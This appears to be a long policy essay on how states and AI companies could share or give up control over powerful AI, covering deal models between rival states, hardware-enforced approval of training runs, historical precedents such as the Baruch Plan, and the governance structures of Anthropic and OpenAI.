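Without a deal, the leading and lagging states usually race, though the laggard may drop out if it falls too far behind. Under the deal Stafford and Trager propose, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader doesn't have to share anything after the discovery that ends the race. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the deal ends permanently.

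In one example, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. The laggard therefore gains 0.45 per period from each discovery the leader makes, without paying for research. The leader also gains 0.45, instead of the 0.9 it could have gained by sharing nothing. In return, it is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

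Paying the laggard in money would be simpler, but the gap between the two would grow with every discovery. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to threaten the leader, which could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would restart its research before that point. The leader would expect this and stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal could collapse before it began. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise. Money can still sustain a deal in some versions of the model, including some where technology can't. Sharing technology works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far away.

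### When the technology deal fails

The deal depends on the size of the gap. These results are from the same example, where losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 4 per period.

| Leader's advantage | Would the laggard accept? | Would the leader share? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | No | Yes |
| 2 units | Yes | Yes |
| 3 units or more | Yes | No |

A laggard one unit behind has too good a chance of overtaking the leader to stop racing. A leader three units ahead is so likely to win that it would rather race than share. If losing reduced a state's payoff by only 1 per period, the leader would refuse a deal at every gap, because it would have less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier, provided the gap is the right size. But if ordinary AI is valuable enough, both states gain so much from breaking the deal that it fails whatever the gap.

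The gap between real states is hard to measure, and Stafford and Trager don't say what a unit of knowledge would be. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises a related objection, that knowledge consists of evidence and a way of interpreting it, so one party can't simply hand it to another like a commodity. A laggard could receive a complete technical design and still lack the experience to improve on it, in which case the leader would have shared less than it appeared to.

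The deal can sometimes last without verification. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research secretly, but an accident would expose it, and it can't openly use what it discovers without giving itself away. If transformative AI is far off or accidents are very harmful, secret research isn't worthwhile, particularly as the leader keeps sharing its technology anyway. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader hands over one unit of technology on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave an honest leader with nothing to share and end the deal. Because each version removes only one side's ability to check the other, neither shows that a deal could last if both sides lacked that ability.

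Verification may matter more if both states keep developing AI at a limited speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two developers that could agree to do this. If the danger from racing is low, no agreement holds. If it is moderate, an agreement holds only when each developer would quickly notice the other cheating. If it is high enough, an agreement holds however long detection takes. Suppose the agreed pace is half of full speed and one developer secretly goes at full speed for a year before its rival notices. It will then be six months ahead, and it will keep that lead if both race at full speed from then on.

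The best historical parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted a treaty that only stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and several were close enough to building one that the superpowers needed their agreement. The final treaty promised the non-nuclear countries the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though about 40 have had the ability to build them.

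Many of these countries also relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, so the treaty was only part of the reason they didn't build their own. Some studies find that civilian nuclear help made states more likely to seek a bomb, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The nuclear powers also gave the other members no say over their own arsenals. The treaty is therefore evidence that sharing technology can keep countries out of a race, but it is little evidence about whether a leader would share control.

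### A rival that wants a say

In Stafford and Trager's deal, the laggard lets the leader win and must then accept whatever the winner does. A government giving up its own AI programme would probably want some protection against that. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that benefits the United States could later withdraw might not be enough for China.

When a rival has little trust in a leading state, the leader can give up less by sharing limited control than by greatly increasing aid. Suppose, using invented figures, that staying in the race is worth 30 to the rival, and the leader offers benefits worth 50 if it stops. The rival sees only a 40% chance that the leader will keep its promise, so it values the offer at 20 and refuses. The leader would have to promise benefits worth 75 to persuade it. Now suppose the leader also gives the rival a right to block certain uses of the leader's most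 powerful systems. If this right secures 20 of the 50 even when the leader wants to break its promise, the offer is worth 20 + 0.4 × 30, or 32, and the rival accepts.

The United States could share control by letting other states add their own tests to the ones its models must pass, or take part in deciding whether and when to use certain advanced systems. It could much more easily offer them seats on an ethics commission or regular briefings, but neither would stop it from doing anything. A state that had abandoned its own AI programme would have good reason to insist on more than that.

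A recipient might also want control because powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). A country whose hospitals and factories ran on American models, for example, would find it hard to refuse American demands if Washington could switch the models off. A right to keep using a model would reduce this danger.

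*Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a proposal called Chips for Peace, in which a coalition, probably led by the United States, would adopt safety rules, prevent the spread of harmful AI, and share benefits to compensate members for the burden of regulation. A country with no prospect of building the most advanced AI gives up little by joining, so money or access might be enough to persuade it. The United States could also offer military protection to places that make essential parts of AI chips, such as Taiwan, in return for secure supplies and stronger controls on exports to competitors. Such a deal would increase America's lead and could make a rival outside the coalition more anxious.

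The calculation also assumes that the rival's right to block would still work after the rival stopped its programme. If the right existed only on paper, the leader could break it like any other promise.

### Restraint as protection from attack

A rival might also attack to stop the leader from winning, a danger that Katzke and Futerman stress in *The Manhattan Trap*. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could lower this risk. They imagine that the United States develops AI far ahead of everyone else's and gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way on everything indefinitely. Other states might fear for their survival, so the United States would try to show that it would leave them alone even if it could subjugate them.

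A leading state might restrain itself out of self-interest. A war with another major power would be disastrous for the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than try to make a nuclear war more winnable.

In one formal model, a rival of the United States compares its loss from war with its expected loss from waiting. For example, if war would mean a loss of 40 and subjugation a loss of 100, the rival will attack if it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 40%. The United States therefore only has to keep the rival's estimate below that threshold, not remove all doubt about its intentions.

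The United States has to reassure a rival less if the rival doubts that AI will be decisive or that the United States will get the advantage. Suppose the rival will attack if it sees more than a 40% chance of being subjugated. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, an 80% chance that the United States will get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would use it for subjugation, the combined chance is 51%, and the rival attacks. The United States can prevent this by lowering the last estimate to about 62%. If the rival were certain about the first two, the United States would have to lower the last estimate below 40%. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint needs to last only until then.

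### Four ways to signal good intentions

Words alone are weak evidence, because a state planning to subjugate others would say the same things. Patell and Guest therefore look at costly signals, which international relations scholars classify by when the sender bears the burden.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Promising in public to respect other states' sovereignty |
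| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending heavily on research into AI that follows rules |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Committing to pay for that research for many years |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | Leaving valuable assets with a third party |

Sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint here. Suppose a war would also cost the United States 40, and that subjugating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive US government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept costs of up to 40 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 140, because it would avoid the war and then gain the 100. The rival therefore learns nothing from seeing the United States bear these costs, since an aggressive government would bear more.

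Tying hands and reducible costs can work even if the rival never learns which kind of government it faces. Even an aggressive government will keep its promise if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. If subjugation is worth 100, a deposit of 150 is enough, but it would be too small if AI later raised the gain to 1,000. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A deposit that is a fortune by today's standards could become trivial to the state that made it.

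Governments also change. If a rival thinks the current American government is 10% likely to be aggressive and each of the next three is independently 20% likely to be, there is a 54% chance that at least one of the four will be. That is above the rival's threshold for war, even though the rival largely trusts the current government. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. It can also arise without an election, because leaders who sincerely promise restraint may become more ambitious when domination is within reach. Appointing officials with a record of restraint therefore helps only a little, and regular diplomacy can at best show a rival that American aims haven't changed yet.

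### Why reputation is a weak bond

A public promise constrains a government only if somebody punishes it for breaking the promise. American voters may not care about a broken promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gains from breaking it. Foreign governments usually punish a state in later dealings, for example by refusing to trade or ally with it, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

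AI could weaken a state's reason to keep its promises by making it less dependent on others. Suppose a state would gain 100 by breaking a promise but lose 15 a year in trade and cooperation for ten years, or 150 in total. It would keep the promise. If AI let it produce at home 80% of what it used to get from others, the loss would fall to 30 and it would break the promise. A government may still want to keep its word because it prefers being admired to ruling by force, but Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough by itself.

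They see more promise in deposits. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike money, the chips could stay there indefinitely and still be useful to their owner, so the United States couldn't wait for its deposit to come back and then attack. It might still capture the chips by force, or have so many at home that it didn't mind losing them.

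A stronger option is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make subjugation impossible instead of just less attractive. The United States might build only AI systems that can't design new superweapons, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks. But nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would also have to confirm that the United States had no secret systems without these limits. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could use to build them.

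The system might also help build a successor without the guarantee. Developers could try to make each generation refuse to help build any successor that lacks it. But that would make mistakes in a system's values harder to correct, and a malicious government could use the same method to make its own values permanent.

Congress and the president could take more modest steps now. They could require American AI developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how models should behave. They could also limit the secrecy around weapons developed with AI and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. At present, a president can sometimes restrict advance notice of a covert operation to eight members of Congress. Patell and Guest think several such measures together might reassure an already uncertain rival, though new rules for AI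 weapons could also alarm it by suggesting such weapons are coming.

The value of restraint depends on the chance of an attack, which researchers' estimates put anywhere from very low to very high. A decisive advantage may not be technically possible. But a government that doesn't want to subjugate anyone loses little by restraining itself, because it gives up an option it wouldn't use. It also keeps all its decision rights over its own AI unless it accepts something like a foreclosure guarantee. A leading state would therefore probably find restraint easier to accept than shared control, and a rival would find it less reassuring.

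### Chips that need several governments' approval

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could give a rival a veto enforced by the hardware itself. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

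Governments could agree on rules for the second processor to enforce. For example, a training run above a certain size might need digital signatures from several states, and the chips would not run it without them. Changing the rules would also require signatures from an agreed group of states. The processor could require an update every few months and block the chip without one, so an owner couldn't keep using old rules indefinitely. The same devices could prove that a model had used less than an agreed amount of computing power without revealing how the model worked.

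Even this wouldn't bind every state permanently. A state that can make advanced chips could leave the agreement by making new ones without the controls, although this would take time and others might notice. In a simple model reported by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement is stable if early detection limits a cheater's chance of winning to 75%, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, a cheater can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times the value of the agreement, which is roughly break-even. Faster detection that lowered the chance of winning to 50% would cut this to 0.68.

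States would also have to trust the chips. An intelligence agency might suspect that the country making them had built in a secret way around the controls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers several ways to build that trust, including a jointly developed design and redundant components from rival designers.

The technology for multi-state approval of training runs is far from ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 proposed mechanisms and puts this one on the lowest of four steps, "speculative". No prototype exists. Designers still have to decide which states would sign, how to protect their keys and what happens if one doesn't respond. If silence counts as refusal, any signatory can stop everyone's work by not responding, but if it counts as approval, a cyberattack on a state's communications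 could deprive it of its veto.

Even a secure way to count the calculations a chip performs, which is a simpler task, would take leading chipmakers an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. Few factories can make advanced chips today, which makes controls easier to introduce, but Ansari warns that this may change before the technology is available. Inspectors could visit data centres much sooner to check how many chips a country was using, but they couldn't physically stop a training run once the country had expelled them.

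### What powerful states have done before

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers the best-known theory of why a dominant state would limit itself. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that the winners of major wars can protect their position for longer by accepting some restraint. In 1945, the United States had by far the largest economy and was the only country with the atomic bomb. It helped create institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and later NATO that gave weaker countries regular opportunities to influence American policy. These countries accepted American leadership more willingly because they had less reason to fear that the United States would dominate or abandon them. The United States could expect its advantage to shrink as other countries recovered, and it wanted institutions that would still serve its interests then.

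The theory fits the long life of America's alliances, but fear of the Soviet Union also held them together. The United States kept a great deal of control. It has a veto on the UN Security Council and enough votes to block the IMF's most important decisions, and an American has always held NATO's top military command in Europe. In 1971, when the US promise to exchange dollars for gold became too expensive to keep, President Nixon suspended it without asking the other countries that relied on it.

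Ikenberry's argument, like MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for accepting a guaranteed share of power, is weaker for a state that expects superintelligence to make its lead permanent. Such a state has little reason to accept limits now in exchange for protection later, because it doesn't expect to become weaker.

The United States offered to share control of nuclear weapons while it was the only country that had them. Its Baruch Plan, proposed in June 1946, called for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority's inspectors would look for violations, and no state could veto its own punishment. But the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan won a vote in the UN's Atomic Energy Commission in December, with the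 Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it couldn't take effect without Soviet consent. The American monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

*International control of powerful technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this period that radical schemes for international control can get broad support when a technology threatens human existence. But support in principle didn't settle who would give up power first. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while its rival still had the bomb. It also expected the United States and its allies to outvote it nearly every time in the new authority, so a seat there would have given it little control. Better terms might not have been enough, since Stalin had already begun an urgent programme to build a bomb. Still, the dispute suggests that a deal on AI would need both sides to make concessions in small,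 matching steps.

The United States gave up its control over the internet's naming system, the directory computers use to turn website names into numerical addresses. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, managed the directory under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to authorise changes to the directory's highest level. In 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took it over. It let the contract expire on 1 October 2016. Under new rules, groups representing companies, engineers, internet users and governments could together remove ICANN's directors and reject its budget.

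Russia, China and other countries had pressed for more government control of the internet, and Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013 made it harder to defend the US Commerce Department's oversight of the domain name system. Giving up that oversight weakened the case for a UN takeover and for separate national systems, either of which could have hurt the American companies that benefited from a single global internet. The United States gave up little, because the department's work was mostly clerical. Even so, Senator Ted Cruz campaigned against the transfer and four states sued to stop it. A president who proposed giving China a veto over American AI would face far more resistance.

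### Where the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI much more in the autumn of 2026 than they had before, but neither gave up any decision rights. At the White House in September, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported the same day, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the two sides were more willing to discuss limits in private. China was also courting other countries with AI models that anyone can download.

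The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. Such a channel could stop one state from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it is easy to accept because each state still decides what to report.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Washington was therefore discussing joint safety measures while trying to stay ahead, which makes sense if it wants fewer accidents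 without sharing its lead.

In March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) explained in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, why the United States and China resist binding agreements. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees no reason to let an international agreement constrain them. China can't accept rules that give outsiders access to its companies' confidential model weights and training methods. The autumn agreements avoided both problems because they didn't limit American companies or send inspectors into Chinese ones. Chips that prove compliance without exposing a model might eventually meet China's objection, but they wouldn't give the United States a reason to accept limits.

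### Whether it will take a disaster

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may be possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. They don't want a crisis, but they expect that one would speed up decisions, weaken vetoes and make cooperation look essential. Experts understood the risks of nuclear accidents long before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, but it took the disaster to produce agreement on international safety norms. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks.

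These crises were followed by new rules, and citing only such cases makes crises look more productive than they are. Wilkinson and colleagues include the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. The Baruch Plan is an even harder case for their view. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was widely known, yet the two most powerful states still could not agree on joint control of atomic energy.

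A disaster can make a state more or less willing to share control of AI. Suppose joint controls would remove a quarter of the risk of a catastrophe that would do a state 1,000 units of harm, and the state values the control it would give up at 20 units. It will accept if it puts the risk above 8%. If an accident raises its estimate from 4% to 12%, the expected benefit rises from 10 to 30, and it will accept. But the same accident might also show that AI is a more powerful weapon than expected. If that raises the value of control to 40, the state will refuse, even though it now thinks catastrophe is three times as likely. An accident that makes AI look unreliable is therefore more likely to lead to shared control than one that makes it look powerful.

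The non-proliferation treaty and the transfer of the naming system also show that states can reach agreements without a disaster of this kind, at least when the most powerful state gives up little. The Chatham House view is more convincing for agreements that would require a leader to give up a lot. Even then, a crisis could come too late, because a state that already had a decisive advantage could respond to an accident by controlling everyone else's AI and keeping its own.

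Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaties in advance that governments could adopt quickly, along with communication channels and the technical means to shut down dangerous models. They find that responses to crises work best when institutions and expertise already exist. The United States and China could go further and sign a conditional agreement now. For example, they might agree that for six months after an AI system caused a certain number of deaths, any training run above a set size would need both countries' approval. Both countries would find this easier to accept before anyone knows whose system will fail. They would also have to choose beforehand who decides whether AI caused the deaths, because the country responsible would have a strong reason to deny it.

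## How a company can make a transfer of control hard to reverse

A company can bind itself more firmly than a superpower can. It can give outsiders rights in its charter, sign contracts with them or make an agreement with a public authority, and a judge can then stop it from reversing these commitments. But the people who design these rights often keep a way to cancel them.

A company may want to make a transfer of control hard to reverse because people discount a promise that it can withdraw, partly because they know the promise will matter most when breaking it would be most profitable. Researchers might accept lower pay, and customers and regulators might trust the company more, if they believe it will hold back a dangerous model.

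Suppose a company promises never to release a model that fails an outside safety test. In this invented example, the promise would earn goodwill worth $3 billion if everyone were certain that the company would keep it. There is a 20% chance that a model will fail the test when releasing it would bring in $10 billion, so keeping the promise has an expected cost of $2 billion. The company therefore expects to gain $1 billion if it makes the promise binding. If it can cancel the promise freely, people will expect it to do so when $10 billion is at stake, and it will earn no goodwill.

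Most real arrangements leave the company some chance of escape. If outsiders know that it has a 50% chance of escaping when it matters, the goodwill and the expected loss both halve, and the company gains 0.5. If they wrongly think the chance is only 10%, the company gets 2.7 in goodwill for an expected loss of 1 and does better than a fully bound company. The opposite mistake hurts an honest company. If the true chance is 10% but outsiders can't read the terms and assume 50%, the company gets 1.5 in goodwill for an expected loss of 1.8. An honest company therefore has a selfish reason to publish the exact terms.

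Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, seems to accept that good intentions aren't enough. In her foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), she writes that the company has made significant progress towards its mission but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

### Who can undo each arrangement

| Arrangement | What it does | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Announces what the company will do | The company |
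| Public benefit purpose in the charter | Makes directors weigh a public purpose against profit | Usually the board and a majority of shareholder votes |
| Special share | Gives its holder a fixed right, such as electing directors | Depends on the charter, which can require the holder's consent |
| Purpose trust | Holds shares or rights for a stated purpose instead of for particular people | Whoever the trust agreement names |
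| Controlling foundation | Puts a non-profit in charge of a business | The foundation's board, subject to the officials who supervise charities |
| Agreement with a public authority | Lets the authority hold the company to its terms | The company and the authority together |

A public benefit purpose is weak by itself because shareholders can press the company to drop it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for governing AI companies, cites the online marketplace Etsy, which investors pressured into giving up its plans to become a public benefit corporation. Even shared ownership may not last. Bank of America handed its credit card business to a cooperative of the banks that used it. The cooperative became Visa, which later switched to ordinary investor ownership.

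Foundations have controlled some large companies for much longer, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the engineering company Bosch. The clothing company Patagonia now has a purpose trust as its parent. Unlike AI developers, these companies don't have to keep raising huge sums from investors. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that a business usually needs positive cash flow to raise money under a purpose trust. It also warns that a company that waits too long may be unable to create one without upsetting powerful stakeholders.

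### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic combines three of these arrangements. It is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted to give its directors reasons to balance profit against the public benefit when its decisions affect people far beyond the company. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the outcome.

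The trust's share, called Class T, has no claim on profits and no vote on most shareholder questions. It lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors, though one of the four seats requires an additional approval (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders elect the other three through their special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote.

The founders' power has some limits. If most of them can't agree on how to use their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes, according to Lichtenberg. The share also disappears if their joint company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

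KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the founders' share is gone. This makes a takeover harder, because even a buyer with enough votes to win every seat would need two annual elections to replace most of the board.

Much of Anthropic's transfer of control has yet to happen. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as they stay and the trust to run it once enough of them have left. The founders can largely choose when to leave, so they have a lot of influence over when the transfer happens.

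Until then, the trust's protection depends partly on Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes another special class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the founders. Its holders have no claim on profits and can vote only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes in September as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule the trust when the employees side with them, the employees can protect the trust by refusing to do so.

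### Who chooses the trustees

The trustees fill vacancies among themselves by majority vote, and they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. One of the trust's five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees have to tell the board's Nominating and Governance Committee about an appointment in advance. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee, so the notice gives her time to object, though not a veto. Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve the committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board.

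The founders also helped select the first trustees. In an interview with Stokel-Walker, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier said this could either preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

It is harder to find out who can amend or dissolve the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examined the company's charter three weeks before the prospectus came out. Under that charter, Anthropic could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Any way to dismantle the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. Under the trust's original design, large enough majorities of shareholders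 could change it without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic didn't disclose how large they had to be.

A voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed was also secret, and loops thought it might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. The prospectus four days later revealed much more about how the company works, but for three years Anthropic had asked people to trust a safeguard without letting them see how its investors could remove it.

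Outsiders even struggled to work out which directors the trust had chosen. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, tried to count them and had to correct his list. The majority ended after 38 days, on 22 May, when the director Jay Kreps stepped down from one of the trust's seats. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties. The seat was still empty on 7 October, although the trust apparently had the right to fill it and restore its majority.

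Even a full set of trust-appointed directors might not decide whether to release a risky model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees choose directors, directors supervise executives, and executives and staff decide how to build and release Claude. Frazier found no explicit requirement that executives leave a decision about a dangerous model to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

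The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then try to prevent the transfer through the directors it had chosen. The trustees would have more influence than they get from choosing directors alone if the company also had to warn them before releasing a model that had failed a safety test, and then wait for the board's approval.

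### How OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had almost complete legal control of the company. Investors and employees couldn't vote directors out. The board had six directors, including Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned.

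The directors gave few details, so employees had little reason to take their side. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's biggest investor and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it. Many employees had also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk.

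Altman was back within four days, and three of the four directors lost their seats. If the directors had refused to give in, most of the staff might have moved to Microsoft and continued the same work there. The directors would then have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff, without slowing the development of AI.

An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. The crisis suggests that a board can't easily remove a popular chief executive when a rich partner is willing to hire all the staff. It is much weaker evidence about whether a board could stop the release of a dangerous model, especially if the board could explain the danger to staff.

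### OpenAI's bargain with two states

OpenAI later wanted to reorganise its business, but it couldn't do so entirely on its own terms because it had started as a charity, and state attorneys general can go to court to protect charitable assets. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so both states reviewed the plan. If either attorney general had sued, OpenAI might have faced years of uncertainty about who owned what.

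OpenAI's restructuring went ahead in October 2025, after the company accepted conditions. Its commercial operations became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares. Its control doesn't depend on that stake, because it can appoint and remove every director of the business, as a memorandum with California's attorney general confirmed. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

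In the acceptance condition, *A* is the loss OpenAI avoided, which was a legal fight that could have delayed or blocked the restructuring. To avoid it, OpenAI gave up the chance to free the business from the non-profit. Earlier proposals would have left the non-profit mainly distributing grants, with little say over the company. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protections than those proposals did.

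OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware is hard for the company to undo because it can't release itself from the agreement. No one outside Anthropic and its shareholders has a comparable role at Anthropic, which set up its trust so that the company itself and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but customers and the general public can't. Unlike those shareholders, a state attorney general has no shares to protect. However, an attorney general has to notice a breach and be willing to pursue it. Both states elect their attorneys general, and a later one might care less about AI or agree to weaker terms.

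The foundation's independence is also limited. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, so when the foundation appoints or reviews the company's directors, those people are partly judging themselves. The foundation also gains $26 billion for every $100 billion that OpenAI's value rises. This money is for charity, not for the directors, but Aprill thinks "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

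OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote. Both can warn their colleagues about problems, but they need those colleagues' support to replace the company's directors.

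### Using a right against staff, investors and partners

OpenAI's safety committee can use its right to stop a release more easily than the 2023 board could use its right to dismiss Sam Altman, because delaying a product is less likely to split the company. Staff who would leave over Altman's dismissal probably wouldn't all leave over a three-month delay, and some of them might welcome it.

The committee's right to halt a release is less useful because someone else normally decides first. An internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or a stand-in normally makes the first decision, and the committee has to step in if it disagrees. Suppose, with invented figures, that the committee learns of serious doubts about a dangerous model in time 60% of the time, and that it is willing to halt the release in half of those cases. It then stops 30% of dangerous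 releases. If OpenAI had to get the committee's approval before every major release, the committee would always know in time and would stop 50%, even if it were no more willing to halt a release than before.

Partners can resist too, even without votes. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the share sale and Google owned 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. But partners supply Anthropic with chips, computing capacity and money, under contracts that set conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic's directors held back a profitable model, the company might miss such a target just when it needed the money.

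Anthropic also owes far more than it could pay without new revenue. Zinner puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September 2026. Each month of delay would lose the company income while its payments still came due. Zinner emphasises that suppliers' having contractual rights doesn't show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

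The share sale probably made the directors freer to say no, at least for a while. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, more than one and a half times what it owes in that first year. Google and AMD also bought shares, which turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash. A delay that cost Anthropic $10 billion would be much easier to accept with that money than it would have been a year earlier.

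Anthropic's staff may be more of an obstacle. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, employees might revolt as OpenAI's did, and they would see their shares lose value on the stock market every day. But Anthropic has long told recruits that its mission comes first, and some may have joined because of the trust. Nobody knows whether more employees would side with Amodei or with the trust, so the trustees would be taking a serious risk by acting on a guess.

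### Protection from investors or from insiders

The best case for these structures is that they protect a company's mission from its shareholders. If Anthropic's investors wanted it to abandon its public purpose, as Etsy's investors wanted Etsy to do, they couldn't outvote the founders or replace the trust's four directors. If the founders abandoned that purpose, the trust could use those directors against them. Stokel-Walker says changing the structure would require substantial agreement from several parties. No outsider can buy control of OpenAI's board either, because buying shares doesn't include the right to appoint directors.

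The protections against the founders and executives are much weaker. No outside group elects the trustees, who may depend on one another for reappointment and need directors willing to confront the people running the company. Those people also control most of the information about what a new model can do. Aprill notes that it is hard to know how well a company governs itself because the law requires it to publish so little.

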